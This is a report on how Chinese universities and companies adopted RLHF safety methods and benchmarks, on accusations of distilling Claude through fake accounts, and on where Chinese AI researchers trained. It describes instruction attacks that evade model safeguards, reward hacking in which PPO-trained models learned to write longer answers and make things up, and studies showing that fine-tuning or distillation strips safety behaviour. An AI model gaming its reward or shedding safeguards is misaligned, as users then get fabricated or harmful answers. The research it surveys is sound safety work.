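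Dai and colleagues took the first version of their objective from a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning under a limit, by Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues. The Peking group had already released OmniSafe, a library of such algorithms, in May 2023. Anthropic had already collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety in 2022, and Meta's Llama 2 had used a separate reward model for each. The new step was to bring the limit into RLHF, with a penalty weight that adjusts during training.

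### What the separation gained

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca with three rounds of Safe RLHF, and researchers red-teamed the model before the second and third. The share of harmful answers on the group's own test fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also compared the models, and the group converted their choices into Elo ratings. The final model rated 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning roughly 89% and 80% of comparisons with it. However, Alpaca was easy to improve because so many of its original answers were harmful.

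When annotators gave one overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Training with PPO on the overall preferences made the model noticeably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The team also tried fixing the weight on cost in advance, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still rated the results below those of Safe RLHF. With an automatic weight, a company doesn't have to repeat the training to find a good value, though it still has to choose d.

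Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, repeated the comparison with newer models and a new dataset. It has 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 questions, and 166,800 comparisons with both separate and single preferences. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against the model it started from:

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, separate |
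|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences gave better results in every case, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. However, the team used ordinary RLHF on the single preferences and Safe RLHF on the separate ones, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the algorithm.

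The new dataset has 19 categories of harm, including national security, public order, copyright and cybercrime, which had no categories of their own in BeaverTails. It also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is brief and people recover from it without help, while severe harm often affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The team drew on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, American film ratings and emergency planning for these levels, so the university borrowed policy ideas from abroad as well as algorithms.

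The group has since studied how long safety training lasts. Its paper *Language Models Resist Alignment* won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper reported that a little further training can push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. This matters particularly for Chinese developers because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. In 2025 the group also extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text.

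### From Peking University to Baichuan

Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, was an early adopter of university alignment research and is the clearest example among companies. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes its second generation of models. Seven of the report's authors were at Peking University, including Yaodong Yang, who leads the alignment group there, and six of the seven also co-wrote the Safe RLHF paper. The report came out in September 2023, a month before that paper. The researchers had already released code for their method, but Baichuan didn't have to rely on it because it could ask them directly.

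Baichuan modeled its safety test on BeaverTails. Annotators wrote 1,400 questions in seven categories, and the team used a language model to expand them to 70,000. Baichuan's 13-billion-parameter chat model gave safe answers 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size. Nearly all the difference came from "sensitive topics", where Baichuan scored 87.1% and Llama 2 scored 53.4%. In the other six categories, both models averaged about 99%. Baichuan had the advantage of having written the questions, as Alibaba did with its political test.

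Baichuan used less of the group's algorithm. Ten safety specialists directed 50 outsourced annotators, who produced 200,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The company first used DPO to repair particular weaknesses, then ran PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Its report lists only PPO's usual four models, with no separate cost model for harm, and doesn't mention adjusting the weight on harm during training. The extra memory needed for a cost model may have discouraged Baichuan, even though the method's inventors were on the team.

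Other companies also seem to have taken up the data more than the algorithm. Alibaba translated BeaverTails into Chinese to test its guard models. At Zhipu, Hou and colleagues cite *Safe RLHF* as one of several earlier efforts, but their annotators weighed helpfulness and safety together and gave a single preference. The tests probably spread more easily because a company can adopt them without changing how it trains its models.

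### Fudan's repairs to PPO

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai worked on the more basic problem of getting PPO to run without ruining the model. Zheng, Dou and colleagues published the results in July 2023 in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's comparisons for English and 39,000 new ones from professional annotators for Chinese.

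With ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss stabilized, but neither people nor GPT-4 rated the answers any better. The assistant had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, a failure the team called pattern collapse. In one example, the reward model gave a much higher score to the longer of two short biographies of the Chinese gymnast Zou Kai, even though the longer one included an invented date and place of birth. An assistant trained on such scores could easily learn to write long answers and make things up.

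Zheng and colleagues found that other measurements gave a better warning of collapse. A collapsing model writes longer answers, chooses its words more predictably and moves further from the SFT model. The reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict how PPO training would go. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version went badly.

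The team tested many possible remedies and combined the best ones in a version it called PPO-max. One of them limits extreme rewards:

$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, -\delta, \delta\right)$$

Suppose rewards have averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one odd answer gets 4.0, which is six standard deviations above the average. If the limit, δ, is 3, PPO counts it as three, so this one answer changes the model less. A tight limit steadied the training for a while, but the same warning signs kept growing, and the team expected training to collapse later.

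The penalty for drifting from the SFT model mattered more. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect. Zheng and colleagues tried 0.05, applied the penalty at every token, and found it critical for long runs. They also trained the value model alone at first and mixed in pretraining text. With these changes, PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing.

PPO-max helped most with safety. On English questions designed to elicit harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time, and called the rest ties. On ordinary requests, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. The PPO-max models still lost to ChatGPT more often than they beat it on harmful questions, but the English model's losses fell from 45% to 24% and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%.

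Two months later, Alibaba's first Qwen report described similar precautions, and Baichuan reported training the value model alone for 20 steps. Both companies could have taken these ideas from Fudan's paper and its released code, though they may already have been using them by July. Engineers in China could at least read about the main early failures of PPO in a Chinese university's paper before either company published its own account.

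Zhipu seems to have known the paper too. Hou and colleagues cite what appears to be this work as one of the PPO studies that used small models. They also cite a paper on length bias that is probably by the same Fudan group. Zheng and colleagues say they hadn't studied how model size affects RLHF, so Zhipu still had to find that out.

Fudan's most direct company tie was to ByteDance. Three of the paper's 27 authors, Yuan Hua, Minghao Zhu and Haoran Huang, worked there. ByteDance therefore had employees who knew about the failed runs as well as the final method. It opened Doubao to the public the month after the paper came out, but the shared authorship doesn't show that it used PPO-max to train the assistant.

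### Tsinghua, Zhipu and the Chinese tests

Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu are hard to separate. Of the ChatGLM paper's 11 authors, five list both Zhipu and Tsinghua as affiliations, four list only Tsinghua and two list only Zhipu. A method could move from the university laboratory to the company's product without anyone changing jobs or reading a colleague's paper.

One of the four Tsinghua authors, Minlie Huang, also runs a group that tests the safety of Chinese models. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported the group's first large test that April. The test covered eight ordinary safety topics and six types of "instruction attack", in which the user words a request to get around the model's safeguards. The team tested 15 models, including OpenAI's, and found that the attacks were more likely than ordinary questions to expose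 problems in all of them. It then released 100,000 prompts with model-written responses. Dai and colleagues appear to have used some of these, alongside Anthropic's, in the first round of Safe RLHF, which would mean that one Chinese university was already supplying another with safety data.

That September the group brought out *SafetyBench* (2023), with more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. These are some of the early scores:

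| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| InternLM-chat 7B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| Baichuan2-chat 13B | 78.2 | 73.9 |
| ChatGLM2-lite (Zhipu) | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Random guessing | 36.7 | 36.7 |

The small Chinese models recognised harm in Chinese about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and did worse in English. Zhipu's later use of the test for GLM-4.5 is documented adoption, but the test was close to in-house because three of its authors, Xiao Liu, Jie Tang and Minlie Huang, had also worked on the ChatGLM paper.

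AlignBench is better evidence of Tsinghua's influence beyond Zhipu. The same circle of Tsinghua researchers created this test, which Zhipu used to compare DPO with PPO. DeepSeek, a competitor of Zhipu, published its own AlignBench scores in January 2024. The test measures the general quality of answers rather than safety, so it could influence what DeepSeek considered a good answer but had little to do with what its models refused.

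The safety tests also led to newer ones. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), from the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, cites both of the Huang group's tests. It combines 1,567 multiple-choice questions with 563 risky questions that a model should decline to answer, which makes up for SafetyBench's main weakness. Its five areas of risk match those in TC260's rules. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used CHiSafetyBench to test R1 and V3 independently of DeepSeek. Academics still cite SafetyBench, for example in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), but none of these citations shows that another company adopted it.

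Shanghai AI Laboratory supplied OpenCompass, a widely used tool that runs a model through many standard tests. Baichuan used it to measure performance in mathematics, coding and translation. The laboratory also published SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. *CHiSafetyBench* also cites SALAD-Bench, but that isn't evidence that a company used the benchmark.

### Where the leaders trained and the students went

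Yaodong Yang is a returnee from Britain. He took a master's degree at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London, then worked for Huawei's British research arm and taught at King's College London before moving to Peking University. American visa rules would have had little direct effect on this career. His doctoral research on multi-agent reinforcement learning prepared him well for Safe RLHF, and he did not need to know how OpenAI or Anthropic trained their assistants.

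The senior researchers on Fudan's paper mostly trained in China. Xuanjing Huang and Xipeng Qiu both took their doctorates at Fudan, though Huang later spent a year as a visiting scholar at the University of Massachusetts. By mid-2023, their group had diagnosed PPO's main failures through many experiments on small models. This is some of the better evidence that a capable team could learn the method from papers.

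Tsinghua's leaders included both home-trained researchers and returnees. Minlie Huang and Jie Tang took their doctorates at Tsinghua, while Yuxiao Dong and Hongning Wang, the ChatGLM paper's other two Tsinghua authors, had come back from the United States. Dong took his doctorate at Notre Dame and worked at Microsoft and Facebook, and Wang took his at Illinois and taught at the University of Virginia. The team therefore included returnees, although the paper reads like the work of people learning from publications. Zhipu's surprise at the problems it met suggests that neither man brought back a working recipe for large-scale PPO. Wang may well have brought more general knowledge, since he had spent years on algorithms that learn from users' choices.

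The students' careers are harder to follow, and the known cases vary. The Peking students worked on Baichuan 2 while still at the university, as several Tsinghua doctoral students did on ChatGLM. Hang Yan, who co-wrote Fudan's paper, later helped build Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2, as did Qiu. Mickel Liu, who had worked on BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and Baichuan 2, left for a doctorate at the University of Washington, where he has continued to study language model safety.

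## Learning from the outputs of Western models

A company can get some of the results of preference training through distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers. It doesn't need to know how to train a reward model or keep PPO stable. American companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of using distillation on an enormous scale. Most of the evidence is in private server logs, but outsiders can test the finished models and run small distillation experiments to get some idea of how much aligned behaviour a model picks up this way.

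### What the student copies

In the derivation of DPO, preference training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose a model gives a clear answer half the time and a rambling one the other half, the clear answer's reward is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. After training, the clear answer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rambling one, so the model gives it 88% of the time.

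A student that trains on this model's answers sees 88 clear ones for every 12 rambling ones. Its loss on an answer y to a prompt x is that of ordinary SFT:

$$-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y|x)$$

This loss, averaged over many of the teacher's answers, is lowest when the student gives each answer as often as the teacher does. The student therefore also moves towards 88%, even though its developer never collected any comparisons.

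Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs works only for the kinds of prompt the developer sends. The student learns tone and format easily because every answer has them. It learns refusals only if the developer asks for things that the teacher refuses, and a company collecting answers to coding questions has little reason to do that. Even then, the training data contains the wording of the refusal but not the policy behind it.

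### Borrowed answers and borrowed judgements

In 2023, a Chinese team could learn from a Western model's outputs without contacting an American company. Stanford researchers used one of OpenAI's models to write 52,000 instructions and answers, trained Alpaca on them and released the data. Microsoft researchers soon added GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, in English and Chinese. The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca, so they probably carry some of the style of OpenAI's model.

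A Western model can also act as a judge, as GPT-4o did when it labelled comparisons for the CHEEMS reward model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to Congress in which OpenAI described a similar shift, from copying chains of reasoning to pipelines that include "reinforcement-style preference optimisation".

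A developer that uses a Western model's judgements of which answers are better still has to run preference training itself, so it needs to know the method. The judgements mainly reduce the need for human annotators. They also pass on the Western model's standards for a good answer, including any bias towards long or cautious ones, unless the developer's rubric overrides them.

### The accusations

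OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI told a House committee in its February 2026 letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to hide this.

Later that month, Anthropic made its first detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered more companies and gave much larger numbers. The counts below are minimums.

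| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
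| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

These figures count requests and replies, many of which may never have become training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected. Even a small count may still matter, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are about as many as the preference pairs Alibaba used for DPO on Qwen2.5.

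Most of the alleged targets were abilities such as coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks, but one was closer to alignment. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

The US government's accusations go further than the companies'. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, issued a memo on foreign distillation campaigns. He claimed that these campaigns let foreign companies deliberately remove security protocols, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July he wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's newest public model, to develop Kimi K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic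 To Build Powerful AI*.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it.

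### The replies

DeepSeek gave its fullest account of whether it trained on OpenAI's outputs in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately added those outputs in the last phase of V3's pretraining, but that web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by those models. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that a DeepSeek paper describes using external data to improve R1. External data could come from many places, so that description hardly amounts to an admission that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs.

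The companies have otherwise said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it reported the February claims in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Alibaba did not reply when Chen and Zhang asked about an earlier letter from Anthropic for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). It also gave no immediate response to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

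Others have answered for them. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is a common technique and that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime too. China's commerce ministry said the US agencies' claims had no factual or legal basis and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted on them, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

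Companies outside China also train on the outputs of other companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own. The complaint against the Chinese companies is mainly about fake accounts, breaches of contract and concealment.

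### What outsiders have been able to check

No independent group appears to have published a check of the account and exchange counts. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw some of the same activity. These methods could plausibly identify a customer, but Anthropic holds the logs and has a commercial interest in the result. The company also told Fox News that it couldn't say precisely how much the Chinese models had gained.

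The agencies' advisory contains dates that can't all be right. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period ended. DeepSeek couldn't have used any of these three to train the original R1. It updated R1 and V3 during 2025, so it could have used some of the listed models for later versions, but the error in the dates makes the rest of the list harder to trust.

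The claim about Kimi K3 has similar problems. K3 came out on 16 July, only weeks after Fable. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator who says Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, though that is no better documented than the accusation. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that the US government had published no evidence. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, an older line of models. The report doesn't say that Moonshot distilled Fable.

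Kimi K3 sometimes introduces itself as Claude, which is the only part of the K3 story that anyone can test. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of answers.

A model may call itself Claude even if its developer never queried Claude. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, dropped every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The fine-tuned models often started calling themselves GPT or Claude anyway. So a wrong name can come from text in Claude's style, even if the text never mentions Claude. Moonshot could have got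 such text by querying Claude, buying other people's conversations or collecting web pages.

The same researchers note that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes says it is DeepSeek when asked in Chinese which model it is. So a wrong name does not prove that a model was distilled from the one it names.

A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs. TechFeed, a Japanese site, summarised tests in which Moonshot's Kimi called itself Claude 40% of the time when it had no other instructions, while Zhipu's GLM always called itself GLM. Anthropic accuses both companies of training on Claude's outputs. Zhipu has known since ChatGLM that training can make a model get its own name wrong, and it may have taught GLM the right one.

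### Whether safety comes across

Anthropic says its safeguards don't transfer when another company distills Claude, but gives no data. The classifiers that block dangerous requests can't transfer, because they are separate software, like DeepSeek's filter, and a model can't acquire them by imitating Claude's answers. Experiments are needed to show whether it also learns Claude's tendency to refuse.

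*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports the clearest test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, without any safety training. They then gave each model 50 harmful medical prompts and used Meta's Llama Guard to judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before distillation | 23 |
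| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B after distillation | 43 |

The student became less safe than it had been and less safe than its teacher. The test was small, at fifty prompts, but an increase of 20 is hard to attribute to chance. But the teacher was a poor example, since it failed two-thirds of the prompts.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of damage in several model families. Student models that learned harmless tasks from a teacher model got better at the tasks but also complied more often with harmful requests. The template, the fixed text a developer wraps around each prompt, could make this worse. The experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged, so the size of the effect in a full training run is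 uncertain.

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. In one experiment, a teacher with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists developed the same preference. This worked when the two models had the same starting model and generally failed when they didn't, which seems to rule out such transfer between Claude and Qwen.

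Newer work makes that less certain. *Imprinting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B on answers from two versions of the larger Qwen3-32B, one normal and one that accepted harm. Students of the harm-accepting teacher were less inclined to avoid harm, and the difference remained after the researchers filtered the data and had the answers rewritten. Safety training with DPO did not remove it either. A separate test offered the models a harmful tool under six kinds of pressure. Both students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of a harm-avoiding one.

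These findings are consistent if training on ordinary answers generally weakens refusals and the choice of teacher model affects how much. A Chinese company that trained its model on Claude's coding answers might then make it less safe than it was before, but safer than if it had used a less safe teacher. Nobody has tested this with Claude as the teacher and a full-sized Chinese model as the student.

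The closest evidence comes from the tests of Kimi and GLM. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi behaved like Claude on the paper's safety questions, but so did other Western models. Kimi also didn't write in Claude's voice, even when told that it was Claude. Moonshot trains its models against its own safety rubrics too, so Kimi's good results could have come from that training, from Claude's outputs or from both.

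Developers can deliberately transfer safety behaviour from one model to another. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model that researchers had made refuse nearly every request, including almost all of 805 harmless ones. Students built on four different models learned its safety behaviour without refusing the harmless requests. The method, on-policy distillation, requires the teacher's token probabilities, but a company querying a rival's chatbot usually gets only the text.

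A student model can learn a teacher's reasoning about safety from text alone, but the results vary. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a student's safety depended on which teacher it had learned from, and that bigger teachers weren't always better. Qwen2.5 14B lost 48% to 57% of its general usefulness after learning from the reasoning of a weak teacher, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters.

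A company that can write a suitable instruction may not need an outside model to produce refusals for training. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), researchers instructed a model to refuse harmful requests, saved its answers and trained the same model on them, so that it would refuse without the instruction. When they left out the instruction and just kept the model's safe answers, the training data consisted mostly of prompts the model already handled well, and safety improved much less.

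## Where the researchers trained and what returnees change

A company can distill a rival's model or follow a published paper without hiring anyone new. What people bring with them is harder to measure. Several groups have counted how many of China's AI researchers studied or worked abroad, and economists have estimated what changes when a scientist returns. The share of researchers who return ranges from 10% to 70% across these counts because each starts from a different group of people.

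### DeepSeek's authors

The most detailed count is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), which covers the people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers, from DeepSeek LLM to R1. It traces them through OpenAlex, a free database of research publications that records which institutions each author has named on papers over the years. The Hoover Institution (2026), the Stanford think tank that published the study, added the V3.2 and V4 papers in a June 2026 update.

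| | April 2025 edition | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In both editions, a little over half of the authors with known affiliations had only ever held Chinese ones. The update has no affiliation for 85 of its 356 authors. The share who never left China would be 65% if all 85 had stayed and 41% if all had been abroad. The authors without affiliations in the 2025 edition had published very little and were probably junior, so the true share may well be above the 54% found among authors with known affiliations.

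Some of these authors are not researchers. The V3 paper lists 197 people, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 annotated data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles.

The update also reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. This can't be read as a return rate for researchers in general, because everyone in the study had contributed to papers from DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, so most of them would be in China whatever other researchers were doing. It is more surprising that about 30% were elsewhere. Some had presumably left DeepSeek, and OpenAlex may have confused others with people of the same name. The update's definition of "internationally mobile" is unclear. Subtracting the 145 authors who never left China from the 271 with known affiliations gives 126, and no whole number out of 126 comes to 70.3%.

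Johnston and Zegart reported in their 2025 summary that nearly 70% of authors with American ties were working in China. That figure is similar, but it covers only those authors, so the two figures don't show that the return rate stayed the same.

### Mistaken identities

OpenAlex uses software to decide which papers belong to the same person, and Chinese names make this difficult. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 100 most common family names cover about 87% of China's population. International databases also usually write names in pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters, so 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei". In the study's 65,241 Chinese physics papers, 81,177 different names in characters became only 68,601 in pinyin. In an extreme case reported in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026),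 OpenAlex credits a single "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications.

The DeepSeek study shows signs of the same problem. At least ten of the 65 American institutions in the 2025 edition are hospitals, medical schools or drug companies, including Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer and Amgen. The list also includes ORCID, which issues identity numbers to tell researchers apart. Some of the medical affiliations could be real, since a statistician can leave a hospital for an AI company, and DeepSeek might hire people with medical backgrounds to annotate data.

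Some of the individual careers are hard to believe:

- OpenAlex places Peiyi Wang at Boston College, and Zegart and Johnston count Wang among those who moved to the United States and stayed. Wang is an author of all five DeepSeek papers and was an intern at the company while at Peking University.
- Bingxuan Wang also worked on all five papers and also appears as someone who stayed in the United States.
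- Zegart and Johnston name Minghua Zhang, who had more than a decade of affiliations at Stony Brook University and the State University of New York, as one of the most influential people in the group. A long-serving professor of atmospheric science at Stony Brook has the same name.
- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to have moved between China and the United States several times. According to College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University, and he told an interviewer that the team behind V2 included nobody who had returned from overseas.

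Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who worked on all five papers the Key Team. In 2025, OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of them, and 14 of those had never held one outside China. According to the update, 31 people appear on all seven papers, and ten of them have never held a foreign affiliation. Anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, unless the update's stricter rule for including authors changed who counted. If they are the same people, at least four would have gained a foreign affiliation in little more than a year while still contributing to DeepSeek's papers. One or two might have taken visiting posts, but changes in the database seem a more likely explanation.

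When OpenAlex merges two people with the same name, it tends to make DeepSeek look more international than it is. If it wrongly gave a foreign affiliation to one in ten of the authors who had never left China, the update's count of 145 would be too low. The true number would be about 161, or 59% of the authors with known affiliations.

Merged records, which combine different people's work, would also inflate publication and citation counts. In the 2025 edition, authors with American ties averaged 101 publications, compared with 61 for all authors. The Hoover Institution describes the American-affiliated authors as the most accomplished group in the update. This may be partly true, but merged records could also explain some of the difference.

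Other errors have the opposite effect and hide foreign experience. OpenAlex can miss a master's degree, an internship or several years as an engineer if the person published nothing under that affiliation. For example, College Towns reports that Zizheng Pan, one of R1's authors, appears to have been an intern at Nvidia, but Nvidia isn't among the American institutions in the 2025 edition. The software can also split one person's work into two records and miss the one from abroad.

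OpenAlex does better in some tests. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that in a hand check of 100 authors, 96% were matched to the right papers. However, those authors had all published at leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark in which OpenAlex had an F1 score of about 0.82 out of 1. She and colleagues reached 0.88 on pinyin names with their own method, which compares co-authors, institutions, topics and citations, but they tested it on only 80 pairs of names.

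The finding that DeepSeek recruits mostly from Chinese institutions probably holds despite these problems. Merging people who share a name would bias the data against it, and Liang's statement and College Towns' search both support it. The number of researchers with American ties is much less certain. Of the 49 in the 2025 edition, 31 are listed with only one year in the United States, which could reflect a visit as a doctoral student or a single paper by someone else with the same name.

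Even a correctly matched affiliation is little evidence that an author trained in alignment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are missing from the list of American institutions, and Google, with one author, is the only developer of leading language models on it. One author's ties to the University of Southern California began in 2007, ten years before Christiano and colleagues published their paper on learning from human preferences. For DeepSeek at least, these affiliations provide little evidence that large numbers of people brought preference training home from the laboratories that developed it.

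### How many researchers return

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked one group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they found 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries.

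The loss is small, at less than 2% a year, but the sample is only 100 people. A true rate anywhere from about 6% to 17% over the six years could easily have produced ten returnees.

The Economist also studied NeurIPS authors, but compared the 2019 and 2025 meetings. It found that the share of Chinese researchers with postgraduate degrees from abroad who had returned rose from 12% to 28%, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The returnees").

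| People counted | Share in China |
|---|---|
| Chinese-origin NeurIPS 2019 authors who were then in the US, followed to 2025 | 10% |
| Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign postgraduate degrees, 2019 | 12% |
| Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign postgraduate degrees, 2025 | 28% |
| Internationally mobile DeepSeek authors, 2026 | 70% |

The Carnegie and Economist figures are compatible. Sheehan and Zhuang left out anyone who had returned to China before 2019, and anyone who finished a doctorate later and went straight back there. The Economist's 2025 figure can include both groups, as well as people who studied in Britain or Singapore.

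Suppose there were 100 Chinese authors with foreign postgraduate degrees in 2019, with 12 in China and 88 abroad. If 10% of those abroad returned by 2025, about 21 of the 100 would then be in China. Now add another 100 who finished their degrees after 2019, 35 of whom returned. The share in China would then be 56 out of 200, or 28%, up from 12% in 2019. The figures for the newer group are invented, but they show how newcomers could account for much of the increase.

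A snapshot can also understate the share of researchers who will eventually return. According to China AI Atlas, a website that maps Chinese AI researchers, recent cohorts are much larger than earlier ones, and many people in them haven't yet had to decide where to settle. Someone in the second year of a research post in Boston counts as not having returned, but may take a job in Beijing a year later.

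The number of people who never leave has changed much more than the number who return. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports the Economist's finding that nearly 70% of researchers with first degrees from China were there in 2025, and about three-fifths had stayed in China for further study. If 60 out of 100 stayed for graduate school and then worked in China, while 40 went abroad and 28% of those came home, China would have 60 people who stayed and 11 returnees. The total of 71 is close to the reported figure, and only about one in six of the researchers working in China would be a returnee.

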